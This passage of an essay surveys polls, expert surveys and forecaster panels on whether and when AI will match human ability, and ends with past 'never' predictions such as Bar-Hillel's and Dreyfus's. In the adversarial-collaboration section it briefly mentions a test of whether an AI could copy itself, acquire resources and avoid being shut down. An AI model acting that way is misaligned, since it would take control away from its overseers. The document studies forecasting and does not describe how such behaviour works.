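People may notice progress at particular tasks without changing their minds about whether machines can match human ability. Gallup and Bentley University asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of that fall was matched by a rise in "about the same", and "better" hardly changed. Opinion about hiring recommendations did not change. "Better" rose only for help with homework, from 26 to 29 per cent.

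These shifts are modest for three years, but a question with only three possible answers misses some changes of mind. A person who thought in 2023 that AI drove terribly, and now thinks it drives slightly worse than people, would answer "worse" both times. The poll also shows that people don't simply rate AI's ability by how much they like it. Their ratings of what AI can do improved over the three years, but their opinion of its effects did not. The share who said that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, close to its 2023 level.

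YouGov sets a harder standard by comparing AI with people who do a job professionally. For YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 adults that spring, respondents rated AI at a random 15 of 22 abilities, first as it is now and then as they expect it to be in ten years. Adding up everyone who said "better" or "about equal" gives these shares for some of the abilities:

| Ability | As good as professionals now | In ten years |
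|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Writing novels | 33% | 38% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Performing surgery | 27% | 34% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 25% |

Across all 22 abilities, the average gain over the coming decade is about four points. Driving is the only ability on which many more people expect AI to catch up. The second set of questions came straight after the first, so respondents may have repeated their answers out of habit. But if they meant what they said, most of those who now rank AI below professionals expect the gap to last more than ten years, though that doesn't mean they think AI will never catch up.

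Past ratings have been just as stable. An earlier wave of the same questions, in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, covered ten of these abilities. For each one, the share who rated AI at least equal to professionals was within four points of the 2026 figure. For driving, the share was 31 per cent in the earlier wave and 30 per cent in 2026.

These answers seem inconsistent with the polls on intelligence. About 60 per cent of Americans say that AI is or will probably become more intelligent than people, yet only a quarter expect it to equal professionals at ethical decisions within ten years. Some of them may expect it to take longer. Others probably mean something narrower by "intelligent", such as knowing a lot of facts. In July 2026, YouGov found that 44 per cent thought AI better than humans at questions requiring factual knowledge, and 18 per cent thought it worse. For complex reasoning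 the figures were 33 and 28 per cent, and for creativity they were 25 and 37 per cent.

British respondents made a similar distinction in the early poll. Twenty per cent said robots would never exceed human intelligence, while 45 per cent said robots would never have the emotional capacity to form relationships with people.

### How the wording moves the answer

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025. Android Central reported that 61 per cent of them thought it likely that AI will keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". Seven months earlier, only 24 per cent had thought it unlikely that AI would become more intelligent than people. These figures don't show that the "never" position more than doubled, because the answers to the later poll contradict each other. In the same sample, 64 per cent thought it likely that AI would be able to perform "any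 intellectual task a human can", and 63 per cent that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it.

Since 61% and 64% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of the sample must have accepted both of the first two statements. Those views are just about consistent if machines will equal people at everything and then stop improving. But by the same arithmetic, nearly a quarter must have thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, which is much harder to reconcile.

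The format explains much of this. People judged each statement separately, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are given. The "never" statement also opens by saying that AI will continue to improve, which hardly anyone would deny. The trackers avoid the problem by making people choose between "never" and other answers, and about a fifth of respondents in Britain choose "never".

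Two polls from the summer of 2026 show how much a small difference in wording can matter. At the end of May, The Economist and YouGov asked how AI's thinking and reasoning abilities compare with those of humans, and 17 per cent said they were better while 43 per cent said they were worse (YouGov, 2026). In July, YouGov asked whether AI thinks better or worse than *the average person*, and 33 per cent said better while 29 per cent said worse. The share choosing "better" had almost doubled in seven weeks, a bigger change than any Gallup found in three years. The most likely reason is that "the average person" may make people think of a neighbour, whereas "humans" may make them think of Einstein.

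The July poll also varied the person AI was compared with. Americans were almost evenly split on whether AI thinks better than the average college professor. Compared with Donald Trump, 52 per cent said AI was better and 19 per cent said it was worse, and the results for Joe Biden were about the same. Democrats and Republicans were both much more likely to rank AI above people in the other party than above people in their own. A person's answer therefore depends on her opinion of the people in the comparison as well as of the machine, and it can change when either opinion does.

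People also differ on what counts as a robot. When YouGov showed British adults a list of technologies, 61 per cent counted driverless cars and automated vacuum cleaners as robots, 49 per cent counted assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and 22 per cent counted cash machines and self-checkouts. Someone who says that robots will never be cleverer than people may be thinking of a vacuum cleaner. She may also hold the convergence view and choose "never" in the tracker because she expects machines to equal people without overtaking them.

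The answers a poll offers alongside "never" also affect its results. An "already" option separates people who think machines have overtaken us from people who expect them to. Without it, both groups would have to answer "likely". A "not sure" option means undecided people don't have to pick a side. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, told 80,000 Hours that when Pew offers this option, up to the low 20s per cent choose it on some questions about AI. In YouGov's March 2025 poll, 17 per cent chose it, nearly twice as many as chose "not likely at all".

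In a 2018 survey, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, asked Americans how likely it was that someone would build high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 50 years. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* defines this as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. The median answer for ten years was 54 per cent.

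This format can't distinguish a person who thinks "never" from one who expects the machines in 2100, since both would enter zero three times. But its numbers can rise or fall by small amounts, and a forecasting panel that includes a sample of the public now collects similar ones.

### Who changed, and why

A repeated poll asks new people each time, so it shows only how the total changes. If 20 per cent of people in two polls say machines will never match human ability, perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps half of those who believed it gave it up and an equal number of others adopted it. In the second case, many people would have responded to something, but the polls wouldn't show it.

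The total can also move when nobody changes their mind. In the early British poll, 26 per cent of people aged 55 and over chose "never", against 12 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. If six in every hundred adults died over five years and new adults with the opinions of the young replaced them, "never" would fall by almost one percentage point. Over a generation the effect could be large.

Even a poll that questioned the same people twice would miss changes in confidence too small to change their answers. Someone whose confidence in "never" fell from 99 per cent to 76 would choose "never" both times. Biswas and colleagues found that people often leave a rating unchanged on a scale from 0 to 100, and a choice between three statements is far coarser. A panel study that asked for probabilities would follow the same people and could record these smaller changes.

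In the July poll, Americans who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to say that it beats humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creative questions. Using it may have changed their minds, but people who already think a tool is good are also more likely to start using it, as participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues were.

Age could also explain the pattern. In March 2025, 43 per cent of Americans aged 65 or over said they never used AI tools, compared with 18 per cent of those under 30. Younger people also rate AI higher. In the poll from the end of May 2026, 48 per cent of adults under 45 thought AI reasoned at least as well as humans, compared with 31 per cent of older adults. If young people are more willing to believe in new technology, heavy users will rate AI higher on average even if using it doesn't change their opinions.

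Comparing polls over time doesn't settle whether using AI increases people's trust in it. The share of Americans who use AI at least daily rose from 12 per cent in March 2025 to 18 per cent in the spring of 2026, while the share who trust it to provide accurate information stayed at just under half. This is only weak evidence against the idea that use increases trust, because the rise in daily use was small. Even if becoming a daily user made a person 20 points more likely to trust AI's answers, six extra daily users in every hundred would raise the national figure by only about one point, well within the polls' margin of error. To settle the question, researchers would have to give some people access at random, or survey the same people before and after they start using AI.

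## Whether experts and forecasters change their estimates

AI researchers see new results before most people do and can judge them better. If evidence changes anyone's mind about machines matching human ability, it should change theirs. Forecasters who track their accuracy have another reason to revise their estimates, because failing to do so will eventually hurt their record. Pollsters have surveyed both groups for years but have rarely asked the same people the same question twice.

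### Researchers who answer "never"

In 2006 the AI@50 conference marked fifty years since the Dartmouth College workshop that gave AI its name. On the first day, the organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines could "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said never, 50 said in more than fifty years, and 23 said sooner. Müller and Bostrom (2016) first published the counts in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, with the organisers' help.

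That 41 per cent probably overstates how many AI researchers held the "never" position. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Luke Muehlhauser, who has studied AI forecasts, as warning that many respondents were probably college students and that some may have taken the question to be partly about consciousness. The answers also depended on the wording. On the same day, the organisers also asked participants when people would understand the brain well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. Asked about the brain's basic operations, 21 per cent answered "never", and 14 per cent did when asked about its architecture.

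Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers then at Oxford, ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to about 550 people: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and two on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in AI. Of these, 170 responded. The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that such a machine would exist, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. They could enter any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

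For the 90 per cent mark, 28 people (16.5 per cent) ticked "never". Someone who is 80 per cent sure that a machine matching human ability will eventually exist could tick that box, because they never expect to be 90 per cent sure. Seven people (4.1 per cent) ticked it for the 50 per cent mark, so they thought such a machine would probably never exist. Only two (1.2 per cent) ticked it for the 10 per cent mark, and they are the only respondents who clearly held something close to the "never" position.

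Some of the other answers are hard to reconcile with this. Asked which research approaches might lead to such a machine, 17.8 per cent of respondents ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", about four times as many as gave the machine less than an even chance. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough. One respondent, like Lucas and Dreyfus, ruled out one kind of machine. In a comment included in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, this person doubted that a digital machine could combine the abilities that different professions need, but thought biological computers might come closer.

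The survey may also have missed people who thought the question foolish. Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called the exercise "a waste of time". To find out whether others had stayed away for the same reason, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email. Three then answered. The dates they estimated were no later overall than everyone else's, but three people are too few to show whether skeptics had stayed away.

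In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, polled a more select group, the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He asked when they expected superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, a quarter said "never", 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years, and nobody said within ten. A fellow who expected machines to match people but not surpass them would also have said "never".

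The most recent figure comes from the news site Cybernews, which surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, four of them (3.9 per cent) thought nobody could build AGI, and more than a fifth thought it already existed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for.

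| Poll | Respondents | What they said would never happen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 people at a conference, many probably students | Machines simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | An even chance that machines can do most professions | 4.1% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | Machines far smarter than the best human brains | 25% |
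| Cybernews, 2026 | 103 published researchers | Machines equal to a well-trained person at many intellectual tasks | 3.9% |

In order of date, the shares answering "never" are 41, 4, 25 and 4 per cent. They vary much more with the difficulty of the question than with the date. The two polls with the most similar standards, Müller and Bostrom's and Cybernews's, both found about 4 per cent, although they were taken some fourteen years apart, before and after the rise of language models. Both samples are small and neither is representative. But if they are roughly right, very few researchers held the "never" position in 2012, so few could have given it up since.

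In a 2025 AAAI survey of 475 people, mostly researchers, 76 per cent said it was unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches (building larger versions of the same kind of program, with more data and computing power) would produce AGI. Like LeCun's, their doubts were about present methods, though people sometimes quote the survey as though it were about whether AGI would ever arrive. The Cybernews poll covered both questions, and 52.4 per cent of its respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Even after subtracting the four people who thought AGI impossible, nearly half the sample thought a breakthrough was necessary but didn't rule AGI out.

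### Expected dates among AI researchers

Since so few researchers answer "never", changes in the dates they give are more informative. In four surveys, AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has asked some researchers when AI could, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It has asked others when people could build machines to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Neither standard requires anyone to use the machines.

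Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table gives the year by which researchers, taken together, saw a 50 per cent chance:

| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
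| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The even-odds date for machines doing every task moved 19 years earlier in eight years. The passage of time alone would have moved it later. Suppose that in 2016 someone spread a 50 per cent probability evenly over the 45 years to 2061 and continued at the same rate after that. If all she had learned by the end of 2024 was that no such machine existed, her even-odds date should have moved to about 2065. The actual answers are more than twenty years earlier, so something else changed them. The largest change, twelve years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between the two.

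But AI Impacts questioned a new sample each time, so these surveys have the same weakness as the public polls. The 2022 survey went to authors from two conferences and the 2023 survey to authors from six venues, and the field grew quickly. Some of the change could come from newcomers who joined because they already expected rapid progress. Only about one person in ten replied in the latest round, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that optimists about the field may be overrepresented among respondents. But Portfolio reports that the surveys probably include too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample.

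A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks, so the occupation date should be no later than the task date. In the latest survey it is 56 years later, a gap nearly three times as large as the whole shift since 2016. AI Impacts doesn't know why. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of typing and translating, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and plumbers. Either way, the task date of 2042 is not a reliable summary of what experts believe. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the task dates far more widely than the occupation dates, which makes researchers sound more confident of early arrival than they are.

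The answers to each question are still worth comparing across surveys, and since 2022 the estimates for both questions have moved earlier every time. This could be because people keep moving only part of the way that the evidence requires, as Biswas and colleagues' participants did with their AI assistant, or because researchers reacted correctly and AI kept surprising them. Three surveys are too few to tell which explanation is right.

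Dates like these also almost completely hide the view that machines will never match human ability. AI Impacts averages the probabilities that respondents give for each year, so the average would still reach 50 per cent in 2042 if one researcher in five gave machines no chance at any date and the other four averaged 62.5 per cent for that year.

### Asking the same people again

A panel study can compare the same people's answers over time, which rules out the possibility that estimates shifted only because different people responded. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events. In the summer of 2025, LEAP's organisers asked what impact AI would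 have on society by 2040, and they repeated the question in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times.

Panelists answered on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each person spread 100 per cent across the levels, from which the institute calculated an expected level:

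| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are modest for nine months in which AI improved quickly, but some individuals moved much more than the average. While 74 per cent of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15 per cent raised theirs by more than a point and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than a point.

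Some of the quarter of the panel whose answers changed may have seriously changed their minds, and people can rationally move in opposite directions on the same evidence. But anyone who fills in ten boxes twice, nine months apart, will give somewhat different answers even if her opinion is the same. This noise pushes roughly equal numbers of people up and down, so the excess of rises over falls, four percentage points, is better evidence of a real shift than the total. The one-point threshold also excludes smaller changes, so a person could move most of the way from "century" to "millennium" and still count among the 74 per cent.

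The changes narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters from 0.36 of a level to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Everyone had access to the same nine months of news, but panelists who follow the field probably saw more of it. This fits Blackwell and Dubins's caution that opinions merge only among people who take the observations into account.

All of this concerns AI's impact rather than its ability to match people. Electricity transformed society without matching people at anything. A machine that matched people at everything might have little effect by 2040 if it were too expensive to use or if governments banned it. Someone who firmly believes that machines will never match people could still raise her estimate of AI's impact after noticing how many companies are buying it.

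In the same survey, the institute asked about ability for the first time, so there are no earlier answers to compare. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists.

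The other 20 per cent includes "never", but also AGI in 2101 or later, a system that costs six times as much as people, a system that a government keeps for itself, and a panel that can't agree. The 80 per cent isn't quite the probability of the convergence view, because the definition leaves out physical work. It is also a median, so it doesn't show how many experts gave a figure near zero.

Questions about what a panel will say are easy to misreport. In an earlier result, experts estimated, on average, that 23 per cent of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The institute presented this figure as the probability of a rapid path, and corrected its wording after a critic pointed out the error in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The question about AGI does ask for a probability, but it is the probability of a majority opinion.

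If the panelists come to agree, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that they agree at all gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the overall even-odds date is around the late 2050s. These figures are rough because medians from different questions don't combine exactly. The even-odds date falls between AI Impacts' two dates, 2042 and 2098, though the definitions differ.

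### Forecasts that have met their outcomes

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2050, but forecasters also make predictions that come due sooner. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists predicted dangers to humanity over the next century, along with many nearer events. Three years later, the institute compared some of the predictions with what had happened. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarises the result for three AI benchmarks: both groups had underestimated progress. The table shows the average probability that each group gave in 2022 to the level AI had reached by mid-2025, with a fourth question about a mathematics contest:

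| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times more probable under the specialists' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. They aren't independent, because better language models contributed to all four. Counting only the Olympiad result gives a ratio of about 3.7. The evidence therefore favours the specialists' view of how fast AI would improve by a factor somewhere between 3.7 and 65, although the specialists were also too cautious. The superforecasters had more reason to be surprised, which may help explain why they later moved about twice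 as far as experts on LEAP's impact scale.

A forecaster can underestimate the speed of progress and still be right about where it will end. Someone who gave the Olympiad medal a 2 per cent chance by 2025 might have given it 95 per cent by 2050. The surprise should make forecasters less confident in their sense of pace, but there are signs that their confidence changed too little. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 per cent in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, about five years earlier than predicted.

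The error is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only fifteen problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Several earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. But the error was in the same direction as in 2022, and the people who made it had every opportunity to hear about the earlier errors.

By the spring of 2026 the panel's short-term forecasts were closer to events. Panelists predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of that year, based on the time a skilled person would need. The measurements came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress the panel had expected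 for the year had arrived in under three weeks.

### Arguing with the other side

Researchers have also tested whether argument can change estimates faster than the passage of time does. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 2100. Half were worried specialists, and the rest were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent a couple of months reading, debating and forecasting together in an adversarial collaboration, psychologists' term for a project that opponents design and carry out jointly. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the results in December 2025. The worried group's median estimate finished at 20 per cent and the sceptics' at 0.12 per cent, and neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

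The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should bring their views closer together. For each question, they estimated how likely they would think a catastrophe was if the answer were yes, and if it were no. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on their estimates, they could expect the answer to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points between them by about one point.

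That is very little for one of the best questions 22 motivated people could devise. One reason is that much of their disagreement was about timing, and events before 2030 can provide little evidence about whether a disaster is seventy or seven hundred years away. When they considered the next thousand years and a broader range of severe harms, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent.

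The two sides disagreed about catastrophe, but both thought machines would probably outperform people at most economically valuable thinking by 2100. The collaboration therefore didn't test the belief that machines will never match human ability. It does show that people can share nearly all their information, argue in good faith for weeks and keep almost exactly the estimates they started with. Whether machines will ever match human ability is also a long-range question, with few near-term events that both sides consider relevant.

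A less committed audience changed its estimates more readily. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an evening at Harvard. Nate Soares, who has co-written a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, gave a short talk, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put objections to him. The question was again about extinction or permanent loss of human power, and 33 per cent of the audience raised their estimates, 61 per cent kept them and 7 per cent lowered them. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs.

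Experts who have heard an argument before have already taken it into account, so hearing it again should not change their estimates, though this can make them look closed-minded. The newcomers' shift is harder to interpret because they had learned something, but had also just spent an hour with a persuasive author in a room full of people interested in his book. Their confidence rose along with their estimates, even though they had seen no new evidence about what machines could do.

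### Forecasters who moved both ways

Over many revisions, a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule should sometimes expect machines to match human ability sooner than before, and sometimes later. The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts the automation of AI research, has published enough revisions to show this. Its scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research in 2027. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. Much of the delay came from a change in the model, which now assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

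Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's scenario. They raised this to about 75 per cent when more data came in. On this evidence, the group had overestimated the speed of progress, while the 2022 tournament's forecasters had underestimated it.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved back from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Their reasons included new measurements from METR, results from newer models, and a shorter estimate of how long it takes for the length of task that AI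 can complete to double (four months, in Kokotajlo's view, instead of five and a half).

One of the listed reasons is that Kokotajlo lowered his standard. He had thought an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This is the reverse of what people often accuse sceptics of, which is raising the standard after a machine does well. Kokotajlo, an enthusiast, may have been right to lower it if working with the model taught him that engineers could manage with a less capable coder. But he moved his date forward without any measurement showing that machines had come closer to the old standard.

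In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The shift by November was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed the work. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such AI an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published their update quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

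The group clearly responds to evidence, but it is possible to respond too much. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 how to check. If someone gives a claim the probability p₀ at the start and follows Bayes' rule until she learns the answer, then on average

(p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … = p₀ × (1 − p₀)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are her later probabilities. Someone who starts at 50 per cent has a total of 0.25 to spend. That is enough for 25 changes of ten points each, or four changes of 25 points. If people's changes regularly add up to more than this, they are overreacting, and if they regularly add up to less, they are reacting too little. The rule holds on average, so a single dramatic year doesn't convict anyone. A fair test would need many questions with known answers, and the AI Futures Project has changed its model and its milestones too often for its published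 dates to provide one.

Larger crowds of forecasters have also moved their estimates in both directions. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, the median date for the first general AI system moved later during 2025 while AI's benchmark scores kept rising. Forecasters who had expected the scores to rise faster had reason to choose a later date. The site's definition also requires one system to pass a long Turing test, answer difficult questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Better results in mathematics and coding can leave AI no closer to assembling the car, so forecasters who had expected robots to improve just as quickly also had reason to postpone their date.

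## Past predictions of "never" and "soon", and what their authors did next

People can change a date they gave in a survey without anyone noticing, but this is harder with a prediction published under their own name. Most people who published predictions about machines and lived to see the outcome either conceded, said they had claimed less than others thought, set the machine a new test, or said nothing.

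### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, was one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation. By the end of the 1950s he had decided that the field's main goal was hopeless. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he argued that no program working without human help could translate as well as a good translator.

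Bar-Hillel's example is a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and "the box was in the pen". Every reader knows that this pen is an enclosure for small children, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. The grammar and the neighbouring words don't show which pen is meant, so a program would have to know how big things are. Other sentences depend on other facts, and nobody can list in advance which ones. Bar-Hillel concluded that the program would need a universal encyclopaedia, an idea he thought too fanciful to discuss.

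Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote more bluntly that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". But just before this, he said that the field was unlikely to leave its impasse "without a radical change in the whole approach". That earlier remark was about the methods of his day, and it was right.

Machine translation eventually improved through statistics, which Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had considered and disliked. His survey of the field, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, has a section criticising researchers who overestimated statistics. Around 1990 a group at IBM built statistical translation programs using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French, and from about 2016 neural networks did the same job much better. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported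 that their system matched professionals at translating Chinese news into English. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then repeated the comparison with whole documents instead of single sentences, and the judges preferred the human translations. Today's language models easily translate Bar-Hillel's example sentence, "The box was in the pen", but people still dispute whether they equal the best translators.

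Bar-Hillel returned to the subject in December 1971 with a four-page paper, *Some reflections on the present outlook for high-quality machine translation*. It was part of a University of Texas study of whether the goal he had called unfeasible was feasible. He died in 1975, long before any program could have seriously tested his argument.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

Hubert Dreyfus's case is harder to score because people still disagree about what he predicted. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that computers could be programmed for only two of them. He wrote that significant progress on the other two would need "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing example was the human brain. He put chess in one of these latter types because good players see at once which part of the board matters,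 whereas a program has to count out moves.

He also reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a chess program in 1960, and that in 1965 no program could yet beat an amateur. In 1967 he agreed to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and lost. He wasn't much of a player, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) points out that he called himself a rank amateur.

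AI researchers enjoyed this a good deal. Alvin Toffler told the story in his bestseller *Future Shock* (1970) and took Dreyfus to mean that no program would ever play even amateur chess. Dreyfus answered that he had been describing only the programs that existed in 1965.

Dreyfus was right that his sentence was not a forecast, since he was reporting only what no program could do yet. He could fairly deny having said that a machine would never beat him. But his theory gave readers grounds to expect this, because it put chess among the activities that needed a new kind of computer. Deep Blue was an ordinary kind of computer, though a very fast one.

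Another of Dreyfus's claims was less open to interpretation, at least as an opponent reported it. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, wrote a long and scornful reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). According to Papert, Dreyfus had argued in 1967 that nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players.

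Dreyfus never thought he had lost the larger argument. "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up," he said in 2007. The people who had given up were those who wrote facts and rules into programs by hand, and his criticism of their methods has good support. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous AI predictions in a 2014 paper and discussed Dreyfus's in a post, *AI prediction case study 2*. They credit Dreyfus, an outsider, with seeing limits in the methods of his time that most of the field had missed. Five years after his remark, programs that learned from examples began to overtake all other approaches.

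### The left turn

The economists Frank Levy of MIT and Richard Murnane of Harvard asked in *The New Division of Labor* (2004) which jobs computers would take. *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* describes how they placed tasks along a line. Arithmetic is at one end because it needs only well-understood rules. Approving a mortgage is close to it, since a credit score is enough to decide most cases. Tasks that depend on recognising patterns are at the other end, and their main example was turning left across oncoming traffic.

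This driver faces "a wall of images and sounds" from cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, trees and perhaps a police officer, and has to judge where everything is and what it will do. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules he uses to do this. They did not say "never", although people often quote them as if they had.

In early 2004, the evidence supported people who doubted that machines could drive cars. That March, the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none got past the eighth mile. But five finished the following year's race, and in 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with someone in the driver's seat in case of trouble. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

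Levy and Murnane kept their general claim but applied it to other tasks. In *Dancing with Robots* (2013) they wrote that people would go on solving unstructured problems, working with new information and doing non-routine manual tasks. By 2018 Levy was considering how AI might affect truck drivers' jobs.

Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus, and Levy and Murnane made much the same mistake. They were right that nobody could write down everything a translator, a chess player or a driver knows, but a machine can do the task without anyone writing it all down.

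### Hofstadter's two changes of mind

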